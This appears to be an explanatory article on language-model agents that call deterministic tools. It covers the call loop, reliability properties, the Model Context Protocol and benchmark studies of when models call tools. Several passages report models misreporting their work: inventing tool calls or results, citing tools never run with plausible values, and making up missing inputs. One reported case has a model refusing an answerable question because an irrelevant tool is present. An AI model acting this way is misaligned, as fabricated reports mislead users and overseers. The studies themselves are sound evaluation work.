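# Language-model agents that call deterministic tools, and how far their results can be trusted

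## How a language model calls a tool, and how this differs from a chatbot

A tool-calling agent is a language model that works with ordinary programs. The model reads a request in everyday language and writes an instruction for a program such as a calculator, compiler or database. Software around the model runs that program and passes back its output, and the model then writes an answer. Many of these programs are deterministic tools, which return the same output whenever they receive the same input in the same state. Even when the program is exact, the answer may not be, because the model writes the program's input and puts its output into words.

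In a tool call, the language model itself only generates text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers. From the text so far (the context), it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model without tools that is asked for 18.5% of 2,347.60 produces the digits the same way, which can work but can also fail badly. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) cites accuracies for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, of about 80% on three-digit additions, 25.5% on four-digit additions and 9.3% on five-digit additions.

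Models have become far better at arithmetic since then, so arithmetic alone is now a weaker reason to use tools. But Karpas and colleagues gave two other reasons that better training doesn't remove. A model's training stops at some date, so the model can't contain today's exchange rate, and it doesn't contain private information such as a company's client list. A person or a program has to look these up.

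### The loop, step by step

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, reduce an agent to a sum: a language model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps track of where the task stands. A single tool call goes like this:

1. The harness puts a schema for each tool into the context. A schema is a machine-readable description of the tool's name, its inputs and the type of each input, usually with a sentence on what the tool is for.
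2. The user's request joins it, and the model generates tokens as it always does. If a tool call is the likely continuation, the model writes one, with the tool's name and values for the inputs.
3. The harness recognizes the call by its format, stops the generation, compares the call with the schema and runs the program.
4. The harness adds the program's output to the context as text. If the program failed, the error message goes in instead.
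5. The model resumes from the longer context and writes either another call or the answer.

In *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a tool call as text, followed by a marker that means "a result comes next". The software then interrupts the generation, runs the program, pastes the response into the text and lets the generation continue. The model never runs anything itself, and the result reaches it as text mixed in with all the other text. A model will usually repeat the result faithfully, but nothing in the loop forces it to.

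The schema check in step 3 is meant to catch malformed calls. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, includes this check in a wider validation stage between the model's proposal and its execution, where the harness can also apply rules about what the agent may do.

### One request, traced

In the percentage example, the context holds the schema of a tool named `calculator`, which takes an arithmetic expression, and the user asks for 18.5% of 2,347.60. The model writes a call such as `{"tool": "calculator", "expression": "0.185 * 2347.60"}`. The harness runs the calculator and adds the result, 434.306, to the context. The model then answers that the amount is 434.31. Even in this simple case, the model did three steps without the calculator: it converted the percentage to 0.185, copied the amount without its comma, and rounded the result to two decimal places.

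If the model swaps two digits and writes 2374.60, the call still fits the schema because 2374.60 is a valid number. The calculator multiplies correctly and returns 439.301. The user reads 439.30, which is 4.99 too high, and no error message appears.

Karpas and colleagues, who built a system around a calculator, observed that once the calculator does the arithmetic in such a system, every remaining error comes from the wrong operation or the wrong numbers in the call. Their system returned the calculator's result directly, but a model that also words the answer can misstate a correct result. The trace is the record of messages, calls, results and final answer. A reader can spot the swapped digits by comparing the request with the call in the trace, but not from the final answer alone.

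### Deterministic, sound, complete, true

People call a tool "exact" or "reliable" without saying which of four properties they mean. A tool can have one of these properties without the others.

A deterministic tool always returns the same result for the same input, but that result can be inaccurate. The calculator that Schick and colleagues gave their model rounds every result to two decimal places. Suppose an agent uses a calculator like that to divide 18.5 by 100 and then multiply the result. The division gives 0.19 instead of 0.185 (if halves round up), and the final figure is 446.04. Repeating the same two calculations will give 446.04 every time.

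A specification states explicitly what a correct result must satisfy. A checker is sound relative to a specification if every result it accepts satisfies that specification. Suppose the harness recomputes each product and accepts a result only if it equals 0.185 times the amount in the call. This checker is sound, but it still accepts 439.301 because its specification uses the amount in the call, not the amount in the user's request.

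Completeness is the converse of soundness: a complete checker accepts everything that satisfies the specification. Neither property is enough alone, because a checker can be sound by rejecting every input or complete by accepting every input. Real checkers often give up some completeness to keep soundness. A compiler's type checker, for instance, may reject a program that would have run without trouble. A solver, which is a program that searches for values meeting stated constraints, is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. If a solver hits its time limit, it has not shown whether a solution exists.

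None of this shows whether an answer is true of the world. If 18.5% was last year's tax rate and this year's is 19%, the multiplication is correct, but 434.31 is the wrong amount of tax. A deterministic database query can return every matching record and still give an address that the customer left in March.

Determinism is also hard to maintain in practice, because it requires "the same state", which many things can change. A library upgrade can change how a function sorts or rounds. A solver with a ten-second limit may finish on an idle machine but time out on a busy one. Data can change too, sometimes by design. The calendar tool that Schick and colleagues used takes no input and returns the current date, so the same call gives a different output each day. Repeating a run therefore requires a record of the tool's version, its limits and the state of its data, as well as the call.

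Two runs on the same request can produce different calls because the software commonly picks each token by a weighted random draw. Developers can turn off the draw and always take the most likely token, though on a shared server tiny numerical differences may still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. Settings outside the model also affect its calls. To make their model use tools more often, Schick and colleagues let it begin a call whenever the call marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, rather than only when it ranked first. Xu lists both random sampling and tool failures as reasons why agent runs are hard to reproduce. A deterministic tool doesn't remove variation in the calls it receives, so if one run sends it 2347.60 and another sends it 2374.60, it returns an exact result for each.

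### What changes when a chatbot gets tools

An early chatbot, in the sense used here, is a language model that only converses. (Many products that people call chatbots now have tools, so the comparison is between two arrangements and not between products on sale.)

| | Early chatbot | Tool-calling agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where an answer comes from | What the model learned in training, plus the conversation | The same, plus the output of programs that the harness ran |
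| What a reader can inspect | The answer, and any reasoning the model wrote out | Also each call, its inputs and what came back |
| What can go wrong | Invented facts, faulty reasoning, slips in calculation | All of these, plus a missing or wrong call, a useless result, or a correct result that the model misreports |
| What harm an error can do | Someone believes a false statement and acts on it | The same, and the agent may itself delete a file or send a payment |

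In an early experiment, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (*ReAct*, 2022) prompted Google's PaLM-540B model to alternate between writing out its reasoning, taking an action and reading the result. The model could search Wikipedia, look something up within a page, or finish. They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning but has no tools, which is close to a chatbot's situation. On HotpotQA, where each question needs two or more Wikipedia passages, the version with tools did slightly worse, with 27.4% exact matches against 29.4%. On FEVER, which tests whether Wikipedia supports a claim, it did better, at 60.9% against 56.3%.

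In 200 HotpotQA runs labelled by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. But faulty reasoning, which includes runs where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, rose from 16% of failures without tools to 47% with them. Searches that returned nothing useful made up another 23% of the failures with tools. Among the correct answers, 14% of those without tools rested on something invented, compared with 6% of those with tools.

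These proportions come from a 2022 model with a deliberately weak search tool that returned five sentences at a time, so they shouldn't be applied to current agents. It still seems likely that access to a tool removes some kinds of error and introduces others, so the overall score can stay the same while the kinds of failure change. The best results in the experiment came from combining the two methods, switching to the other when the first ran out of steps or its sampled answers disagreed too much.

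The last row of the table matters most when a tool can change things, not just look them up. Xu recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are, so that a read-only query runs with few checks while a payment or deployment triggers more verification or a person's confirmation. People disagree about how far a harness should make such checks compulsory.

### From MRKL to a common standard

Programs have long answered questions by calling other programs, but the present line of work began to take shape in 2022 with Karpas and colleagues at AI21 Labs. In their MRKL design (Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language, pronounced "miracle"), a neural network called a router sends each request to one of several expert modules. Some modules are neural and others are symbolic, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database. If no expert fits, the request goes to a general language model.

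The hard part was extracting the right inputs from ordinary language. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to do this for arithmetic. The calculator was equally accurate in every test, so differences in the scores came from how well the model extracted the inputs. After training only on single-digit sums, the model still passed on numbers of up to nine digits almost perfectly, and its lowest score was 98%, on six-digit multiplication. Changes in phrasing caused more errors. A model trained on numerals got only 15.6% right when the numbers were written as words ("twenty seven plus thirteen"), while a model trained on words got 98.7% right on numerals.

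Two prompting methods followed that autumn, ReAct and *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022). In *PAL*, the model writes a short Python program instead of working out the answer in prose, and the Python interpreter runs the program to produce the answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised accuracy from 65.6% with chain of thought to 72.0% with the same underlying model, OpenAI's Codex. When the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 20% or 23% with chain of thought (the paper gives both figures) and to about 61% with programs.

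To find out why, they compared the written reasoning for the easy and hard versions of 25 questions, and in 16 of them it was nearly identical. So the model's mistakes were mostly in the arithmetic, which is a good reason to give the arithmetic to a tool. But the programs also lost about 11 points, even though Python multiplies seven-digit integers correctly. That loss must come from either the programs the model wrote or the altered questions themselves.

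PAL also differs from the loop above in that the interpreter's output went straight to the user, so the model could not misreport it or use it to repair a faulty program. Gao and colleagues noted that one could run the code piece by piece and feed the results back to the model, but for simplicity they ran it once at the end. ReAct feeds every observation back, and most later agents do the same.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the original explanation of why ReAct worked. It attributes ReAct's performance in AlfWorld, a text-based game, to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to the interleaving of reasoning and action. Even trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, made performance worse. This is a serious objection to the claim that the format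 improves planning, but the loop still gets results from a program, however the model came to write the call.

Vendors then made the loop a product feature. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (13 June 2023) introduced it for the company's models. The blogger Willison described how it works in a note published the same day, *OpenAI*. A developer sends schemas for one or more functions, the model returns a structured description of the call it proposes, and the developer's code executes the call and sends back the result. Willison called this effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. Developers no longer had to invent a call format and get the model to follow it.

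They still had to connect each application to each tool. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented an open standard for these connections, on the grounds that every new data source needed its own custom one. Five applications and twenty tools need up to a hundred separate connectors, but only twenty-five if both sides follow one standard. Under the protocol, as van Duijn and colleagues describe it, the AI application acts as a host and runs a client for each connection. At the other end, a server offers tools, resources such as files, and ready-made prompts. The client can request a list of what a server offers, so the harness can get a tool's schema from the server and a programmer doesn't have to type it in.

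The protocol has since spread widely. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. This is a vendor's figure, and it counts downloads, which automated systems can repeat many times, rather than working agents. The July 2026 version gave the protocol a stateless core, in which messages are exchanged as separate requests and responses. The project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), also lists stricter authorization and a formal framework for extensions among the changes. Only the protocol is stateless, so the database behind a server can still change between calls. The standard governs how a call is transmitted and doesn't check whether the values in it are right, so a call with 2374.60 in it would go through normally.

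### How models learn to call tools

ReAct and PAL relied on a few examples in the prompt. Toolformer was an early attempt to train the model itself to call tools, without people labelling thousands of calls. Schick and colleagues had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert possible calls at many points in a large collection of ordinary web text. They ran every call and kept only those whose results made the words that followed easier to predict.

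Let L⁺ be the model's prediction error on the following words when it is given the call and its result. Let L⁻ be the smaller of its errors when it is given no call and when it is given the call without its result. The authors kept a call if L⁻ − L⁺ was at least some threshold. Including the error for the call without its result prevents a call from being kept merely because its wording gives a hint. The authors then trained the model on the text with the kept calls in it.

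The trained model beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points on three tests that ask for a missing fact. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. These gains don't show that the tool's results were exact. The filter selects calls that help predict existing text, even if the results are false, and the tool behind the gains was a question-answering system that was itself a language model, so its results were also predictions.

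Current training puts more weight on whole tasks. According to Xu, developers commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate traces, or recorded runs with their tool calls and outcomes. A small mistake can then put the model in a situation that no recorded run covers, and its errors compound. Reinforcement learning addresses this by letting the model attempt tasks and strengthening the behaviour that leads to reward. However, attempts take substantial resources when each one involves real tool calls, and the reward may arrive only at the end of a long run.

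The effect of training depends on what it rewards. Training that rewarded only successful execution would make the model more likely to repeat the call with 2374.60, because that call runs without error. Basing the reward on whether the final figure matches 434.31 would avoid this.

### Is this neuro-symbolic AI?

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with a program that works on explicit symbols and rules. Karpas and colleagues already used the term for MRKL. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, draw the boundary very wide: for them the symbolic part can be any computer program, including one that a language model uses as a tool. They describe systems along four scales, whose initials give the name:

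- Reasoning runs from patterns implicit in a network's weights to explicit formal steps.
- Assurances run from none at all to requirements that the design itself guarantees.
- Interfacing runs from opaque internal numbers to symbols that people can read and change.
- Learning covers how far a system learns from data, from prior knowledge, or from both while also revising that knowledge.

A language model moves on these scales when it gets tools. Part of its reasoning becomes explicit, since a program with defined rules carries it out. Running code and tests gives some assurance, and the calls are readable. But Chiatti and colleagues add that reliability also depends on which tool the model selects and how it combines the results, and they call both "often brittle". The label "neuro-symbolic" therefore describes how a system is built but is little help in deciding whether to believe its answer,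 since it applies equally to the run with the swapped digits and the correct one. Chiatti and colleagues concede that their treatment is only qualitative and that practical use will need formal definitions and metrics.

Chiatti and colleagues want neural networks and symbolic programs to be much more closely integrated. They point to Google DeepMind's Alpha systems, such as AlphaProof, and credit this tight coupling for the systems' performance. In AlphaProof, the network works inside the formal structure by proposing steps in a proof. Lean, a program that verifies each step, guarantees that the finished proof is correct. For industry, they want to replace the improvised code between components with symbolic parts that developers can train along with the network. They also mention a technique that gives zero probability to any output that would break a stated rule.

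In the percentage example, a rule about the grammar of calls would allow 2374.60. A rule that allows only numbers found in the user's request would block it, but it would also block a correct call when the user had written the amount in words. The tighter design requires someone to think of the right rule beforehand for each kind of task.

Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports some evidence for hybrids from robotics. In a Tufts University study, a system that combined a neural network with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version it had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural models never did.

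That large gap is good evidence for having a planner. But as Marcus describes it, the study compares having a planner with having none. To settle the argument over integration, it would have to compare a tightly built hybrid with a general model that calls the same planner as a tool. Marcus says that the hybrid was purpose-built and that he would prefer a general system that can work out what each occasion needs. The loose loop at least allows for that breadth, since a developer can add a schema to let the same model call a different program.

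## Deciding whether to call a tool, and writing a valid call

Before any program runs, the model must decide whether the request needs a tool, which of the developer's tools fits, and what values to put in the call. If the model skips a needed call, the trace has no tool result. If it picks the wrong tool, the result is about something else. A wrong value, like the swapped digits in the percentage example, is harder to spot.

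Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance*, judge recorded calls by similar criteria. They check whether the tool was appropriate, whether the call came at the right time, and whether its input was correct in form and meaning.

### When a call is worth its cost

A call takes time, often costs money and can go wrong. Let p be the probability that the model answers correctly unaided, q the probability that it answers correctly with the tool, V the value of a correct answer and c the value of the time and money spent on the call. The call is worth making if (q − p) × V is greater than c. Even with a perfect calculator, q is below 1, because the model can write the wrong call or misreport the result.

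*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a model may be unlikely to answer correctly without a tool. The numbers may be too large to compute reliably, the model may lack the fact, or the task may have too many steps to follow without error, such as tracing twenty rounds of an algorithm.

For arithmetic, p is now very high in the strongest models. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested models on 220 problems, covering sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Working in text, GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. For models like these, a calculator adds almost nothing to accuracy on everyday percentages.

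Calling the calculator can still be worthwhile, because it uses very few resources and the model's remaining errors come without warning. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums were complete answers in the same form as the correct ones. Mohsenvand also proves that when each step can read the earlier ones, as in written-out reasoning, no finite set of tests can guarantee correctness on longer problems. An accountant who needs every total to be right therefore has a reason to use the calculator even if the model scores well on tests.

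Small models need a tool for much easier arithmetic than large models do. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications of up to three digits by four, which they had to answer without any working. The models got between 25.0% and 60.8% right. Qwen3.5-2B's average relative error was only 1.1%, so a reader who checked only the rough size of an answer would often miss the mistake.

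When a question depends on current or private facts, the probability p that the model answers correctly without a tool is close to zero, however good the model is at arithmetic, so the case for calling a tool is clear.

Offering a tool can make a model's answers worse on problems it usually solves without one. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) ran models eight times without tools on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For each model, they then split the problems into simple ones, which it got right at least half the time, and complex ones. With tools available, accuracy on the simple problems fell from 99.3% to 95.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 98.0% to 86.5% for Gemini 3. Tools helped on the complex problems, where Gemini 3's accuracy rose from 11.9% to 62.9%. The sorting probably exaggerates both changes, because some problems land in a group by luck,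 and a model's results on those will tend to return to its usual rate on any second run, with or without tools.

GPT-5.2 lost those four points while making only about one call per ten simple problems, so the calls alone could explain the loss only if more than four in ten of them spoiled an answer. It seems more likely that merely having a tool available caused some of the loss. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *When Tools Get in the Way*. They wrote 500 questions that models can answer from memory and asked each one both without a tool and with a tool from the same subject that couldn't answer it. For example, they asked for an indefinite integral while offering a tool that computes definite ones.

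Across six models, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when a tool was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but when given a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. GPT-OSS 20B lost only about one percentage point, and Grok 4.1 Fast lost none. None of the six is a current flagship, so the size of the drop may not carry over to newer systems. The effect is easy to test for by running the same questions with the tools removed.

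Adding a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers and brought Flash-Lite back up to 64.4%. It also somewhat reduced tool use on questions that needed the tool.

### Calling too often

Sun and colleagues' test, When2Tool, has easy tasks that most models can do without tools and hard ones that they almost never can. When the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B no instruction about whether to call tools, it made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

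Telling a model that tools are expensive and should be used sparingly cuts necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. For every call per task that it saved, Qwen3-4B lost 17.3 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42.4 points on hard ones. The effect depends on the model, since Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy under the same instruction. Asking the model to reason first about whether it needs a tool helped some models on easy tasks but badly hurt the two Llama models. They described the call they were going to make and then never wrote a valid one, and the smaller model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

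Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a model would fail without a tool, based on the network's internal numbers just before it began to write. Given one task that needs the tool and one that doesn't, the probe ranks them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. When they used the probe's prediction to write the opening sentence of the model's reply ("I can solve this directly", for instance), tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

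The title's claim that agents "already know" when to call is a little strong. The probe was trained on labelled tasks from the same benchmark, and a trained classifier's ability to extract a signal doesn't mean the model knows when to call and fails to act on it. The result is still useful for anyone who runs an open model, but developers who reach a model only through a vendor's service usually can't see the internal numbers that the probe needs.

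Training may be part of the reason models make unnecessary tool calls. Zeng and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning rewards only a correct final answer, the number of tool calls rises during training, eventually by 65%. Such a reward does not penalize unnecessary calls. A reward that also counted efficiency cut the calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy.

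They also found no consistent link between how well a model could solve a problem alone and how often it called a tool. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it almost always solved without tools, but often made none on problems it almost never solved without them. So the same model can overuse tools on some problems and underuse them on others, and fewer calls overall don't show that its decisions have improved.

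### Skipping calls that the task requires

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured both errors. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, spread evenly over finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a mock tool whose result deliberately contradicts what the model is likely to remember. For example, if a model remembers a company's share price as about 180 dollars and the tool returns 243, an answer of 243 shows that the model used the tool, and an answer near 180 suggests that it didn't. The other 250 tasks offer the same tools but need none.

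Each failed tool run gets one of four labels:

- Tool-Skip: the task needed a tool, but the trace contains no valid executed call.
- Result-Ignore: the model called the tool but didn't use what came back.
- Output-Fabrication: the model called the tool and added invented details to the result.
- Unnecessary-Tool-Use: the model called a tool on a task that needed none.

A fixed set of rules and two language models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, vote on the label. Their agreement was fairly good, at 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results, in percent, for seven of the 19 models. The first four columns of figures cover the 750 tasks that need a tool, and the last covers the 250 that don't.

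| Model | Clean use | Skipped | Ignored result | Fabricated | Unnecessary call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33 | 19.87 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28 | 15.64 | 4.41 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.14 | 14.17 | 5.48 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00 | 18.57 | 2.02 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 | 2.02 | 77.73 |
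| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 | 98.39 |

Grok-4.3 scored highest, but its lead over the next model, another Grok model at 84.11%, could be due to chance. Both score lower, at 80.67%, under the fixed rules alone because those rules miss some faithful paraphrases.

In every one of the 19 models except Llama-3.1-8B, skipping the call was more than twice as common as ignoring the result. So for most of these models, a developer would gain more from checking that the model called the tool than from checking how it used the result. The first check is simple, since the harness can detect whether it ran a tool.

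The final answer doesn't always show that a model skipped a tool call. Soni left one model, glm-4-9b, out of the main ranking because it made no executed calls on the tasks that needed them. Yet some of its answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values.

Llama-3.1-70B called tools on 77.73% of the tasks that didn't need them. Qwen2.5-72B, which is almost the same size, never did so, and size alone evidently doesn't produce good judgement about when to call. Llama-3.1-70B also skipped almost a quarter of the calls it should have made, which makes it the clearest case of both faults in one model.

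These percentages don't measure error rates in real use. A skipped call nearly always gives a wrong answer here because the mock results are designed to contradict what the model remembers, whereas a real share price may be close to the remembered one. The label also covers malformed calls, so it mixes bad decisions with bad formatting. Every task is a single question with no chance to correct a mistake. The 19 models include no Gemini model, and the only ones from OpenAI and Anthropic are GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

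### Calling tools that don't exist

Sometimes the right decision is to say that no suitable tool is available. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 296 tools, each paired with two requests that only that tool could fulfil. In one setting, the request names a tool but the model has none. In the other, the model has an irrelevant tool instead of the right one, such as a calculator for a weather question. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether the tested model admitted that it couldn't do the task or instead invented a tool, misused the irrelevant one or made up an answer.

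They wanted to know whether training a model to reason makes this worse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool tasks by reinforcement learning in two ways that differed only in whether the model had to write out its reasoning before each call:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Invented, no tool (%) | Invented, distractor (%) | Score on the training task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
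| Trained to call directly | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

The model also invented more calls after reinforcement learning on GSM8K, which involves no tools. In all eight pairs of models that Yin and colleagues compared, the version with more reasoning invented more calls, both with no tool and with a distractor. The increases were much smaller in large models. From DeepSeek-V3 to the reasoning model R1, the rate rose from 10.8% to 17.6% with no tool and from 33.8% to 42.6% with a distractor. For Kimi K2, it rose from 1.0% to 4.4% and from 15.5% to 21.3%, respectively.

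Reasoning training probably raises the rate of invented calls, at least in the open models tested. I'm less sure of the further claim that the reasoning step causes the increase. That claim rests on one 7-billion-parameter model, and the version that reasoned also learned far more of the training task (0.45 against 0.28). Perhaps any method that trained the model as effectively would have made it as likely to call tools. The judge's strict rules also count a direct answer as a hallucination even when the model doesn't mention a tool.

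Instructing the trained model to use only the tools provided barely helped. It still made things up in 87.5% of cases where no tool was available. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest replies reduced this to 55.8%, but the model's score on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

Studies of newer models provide related evidence but don't repeat the experiment. Zeng and colleagues tested models on tasks where every available tool was irrelevant. Leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, correctly made no call 80.2% of the time on average, and open models 62.5%. However, the test doesn't compare the same model with and without reasoning training. In ToolFailBench, the reasoning model Grok-4-1-Fast-Reasoning called a tool on only 0.40% of the tasks that needed none. Reasoning models can evidently avoid unnecessary calls when they are able to answer by themselves, but The Reasoning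 Trap concerns requests that they can't fulfil.

### Picking from many tools and filling in the values

Choosing the right tool gets harder as the number of tools grows. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, reports that failure rates generally rise with the size and variety of the tool set. Every tool's schema takes up room in the context, and a long list is more likely to contain near-duplicates, such as `get_customer` and `find_client`. A harness can search the list first and show the model only a handful of likely tools, but if the search misses the right one, the model has only unsuitable tools to choose from.

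ToolScan (2024), an early classification summarized by Albayaydh and colleagues, lists seven kinds of tool-calling error: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, wrong argument values and invalid formatting. The list is still useful for separating the errors software can catch from those it can't. A schema check catches invented functions, wrong argument names, wrong types and invalid formatting, but it can't detect a wrong value or a missing call.

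Wrong values often come from requests that leave something out. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which models tended to make up a plausible value for a missing input instead of asking the user. If someone says "book me a table for Friday" and the schema requires a number of guests, the model may well write 2.

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard is the standard test of whether models produce correct calls. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, the best models are fairly strong at picking one function in a single exchange, but do much worse when they must keep track of earlier turns, decide whether to call at all, or carry out long sequences of steps.

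Several 2026 papers report scores on the leaderboard's tasks, but their set-ups differ, so the scores can't be ranked against each other. In *Towards Robust Tool Use*, GPT-5 nano scored 53.8% and DeepSeek-V3 58.8% on the third version of the tasks. When Wang and colleagues added advice drawn from records of earlier calls, GPT-5 nano's score rose to 64.4%.

*Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 matched the reference call in only 5.7% of cases without examples, but in 61.6% with three. The low score came from calls that the software couldn't parse, so it mostly measures unfamiliarity with the required format. Qwen3-8B, a small model trained specifically for these tasks, beat the best of four frontier models on them by 12.6 points. It is therefore hard to judge a model from a leaderboard score without knowing what format the test required.

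A higher score doesn't guarantee that a model will make fewer unwarranted calls, either. In *The Reasoning Trap*, training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks from 13.6% to 23.5%, but it also raised the model's rate of invented calls to 90.2%.

### What constrained decoding secures

Formatting errors have a direct fix. In constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would break a given format while the model is still writing. It works like this:

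1. The harness, or the vendor's software that runs the model, converts the schema into rules about which text may come next at each point.
2. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
3. The software masks the tokens that the rules forbid, which means it sets their probability to zero. It scales up the rest so that they add to 1.
4. It picks a token from those that remain, moves to the next point in the rules and repeats.

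If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, each token in A gets a new probability of p(t) divided by the sum of p over A, and every other token gets zero. A finished call must therefore fit every part of the schema that the software enforces. The model can't misspell an argument name or put text where a number belongs. It can still run out of tokens before it finishes the call.

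Suppose that on 7 October 2026 a user asks how many dollars 500 euros would have bought on 14 March last year. The tool `exchange_rate` requires two currency codes and a date written as year, month and day. The model writes `{"tool": "exchange_rate", "from": "EUR", "to": "USD", "date": "2026-03-14"}`. The call is valid, with a real date in the right format, but the year should be 2025. The tool returns the correct rate for the wrong day, and the user has no reason to suspect an error.

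The mask couldn't have prevented this. Suppose each digit is one token and the model has written `202`. It gives 6 a probability of 0.55, 5 a probability of 0.40, and characters that don't belong in a date the remaining 0.05. The mask removes those characters and divides the other probabilities by 0.95, so 6 rises to about 0.58 and 5 to about 0.42. The wrong year, 2026, is still the more likely choice. A rule that forbids future dates wouldn't help either, because March 2026 is already past.

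Constrained decoding can encourage made-up values. If the schema requires a number of guests and the mask applies from the first token, the model cannot write "How many people?" and must produce a number. A developer can avoid this by letting the model choose between ordinary text and a call before the mask begins, or by allowing an explicit "unknown" value that makes the harness prompt the user.

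A dedicated function-calling mode doesn't ensure that a model makes the right number of calls, either. Albayaydh and colleagues report that on leaderboard tasks offering several functions, models in this mode made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 for models that wrote their calls as ordinary text.

Training can improve both the decision to call a tool and the values passed to it, at least in a narrow field. Mohsenvand trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to call its own arithmetic routine during a conversation. The trained model made 98.9% of the calls it should have, compared with 80.9% for the untrained model given four examples. Of the calls it made, 99.4% were appropriate. But it wrote the correct computation for only 92.8% of word problems. Because the routine is exact, most of the remaining errors come from translating words into a calculation.

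For the exchange-rate request, the simplest protection is to put today's date in the context and have the harness print the date from the call next to the answer, such as "rate for 14 March 2026". The user knows which year they meant and can see if the call used a different one.

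## Checking code with compilers, interpreters and tests

Tool output is more likely to expose an agent's mistakes when it writes code than when it looks up an exchange rate. A lookup for the wrong year returns an ordinary-looking rate, but a wrong program often fails to compile, crashes, or returns a value that contradicts a test. The harness adds the error to the context as text, and the model writes another version. The agent repeats this cycle until the tests pass or it runs out of steps.

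### One program, three versions

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers and supplies one test: the median of 3, 1 and 2 should be 2. The model writes it in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript in which programmers state what type of value each function takes and returns:

```typescript
function median(nums: number[]): number {
  const sorted = nums.sort();
  const mid = Math.floor((sorted.length + 1) / 2);
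  return sorted[mid].toFixed(1);
}
```

1. The harness runs the compiler, which reports a type error in the `return` line. The function is supposed to return a number, but `toFixed` turns a number into text.
2. The model deletes `.toFixed(1)`, and the second version compiles.
3. The harness runs the test. The function sorts the list into 1, 2, 3 and computes position 2. Positions start at 0, so it returns 3 and the test fails.
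4. The model changes the calculation of `mid` to `Math.floor(sorted.length / 2)`. The position is now 1, the function returns 2, and the test passes.

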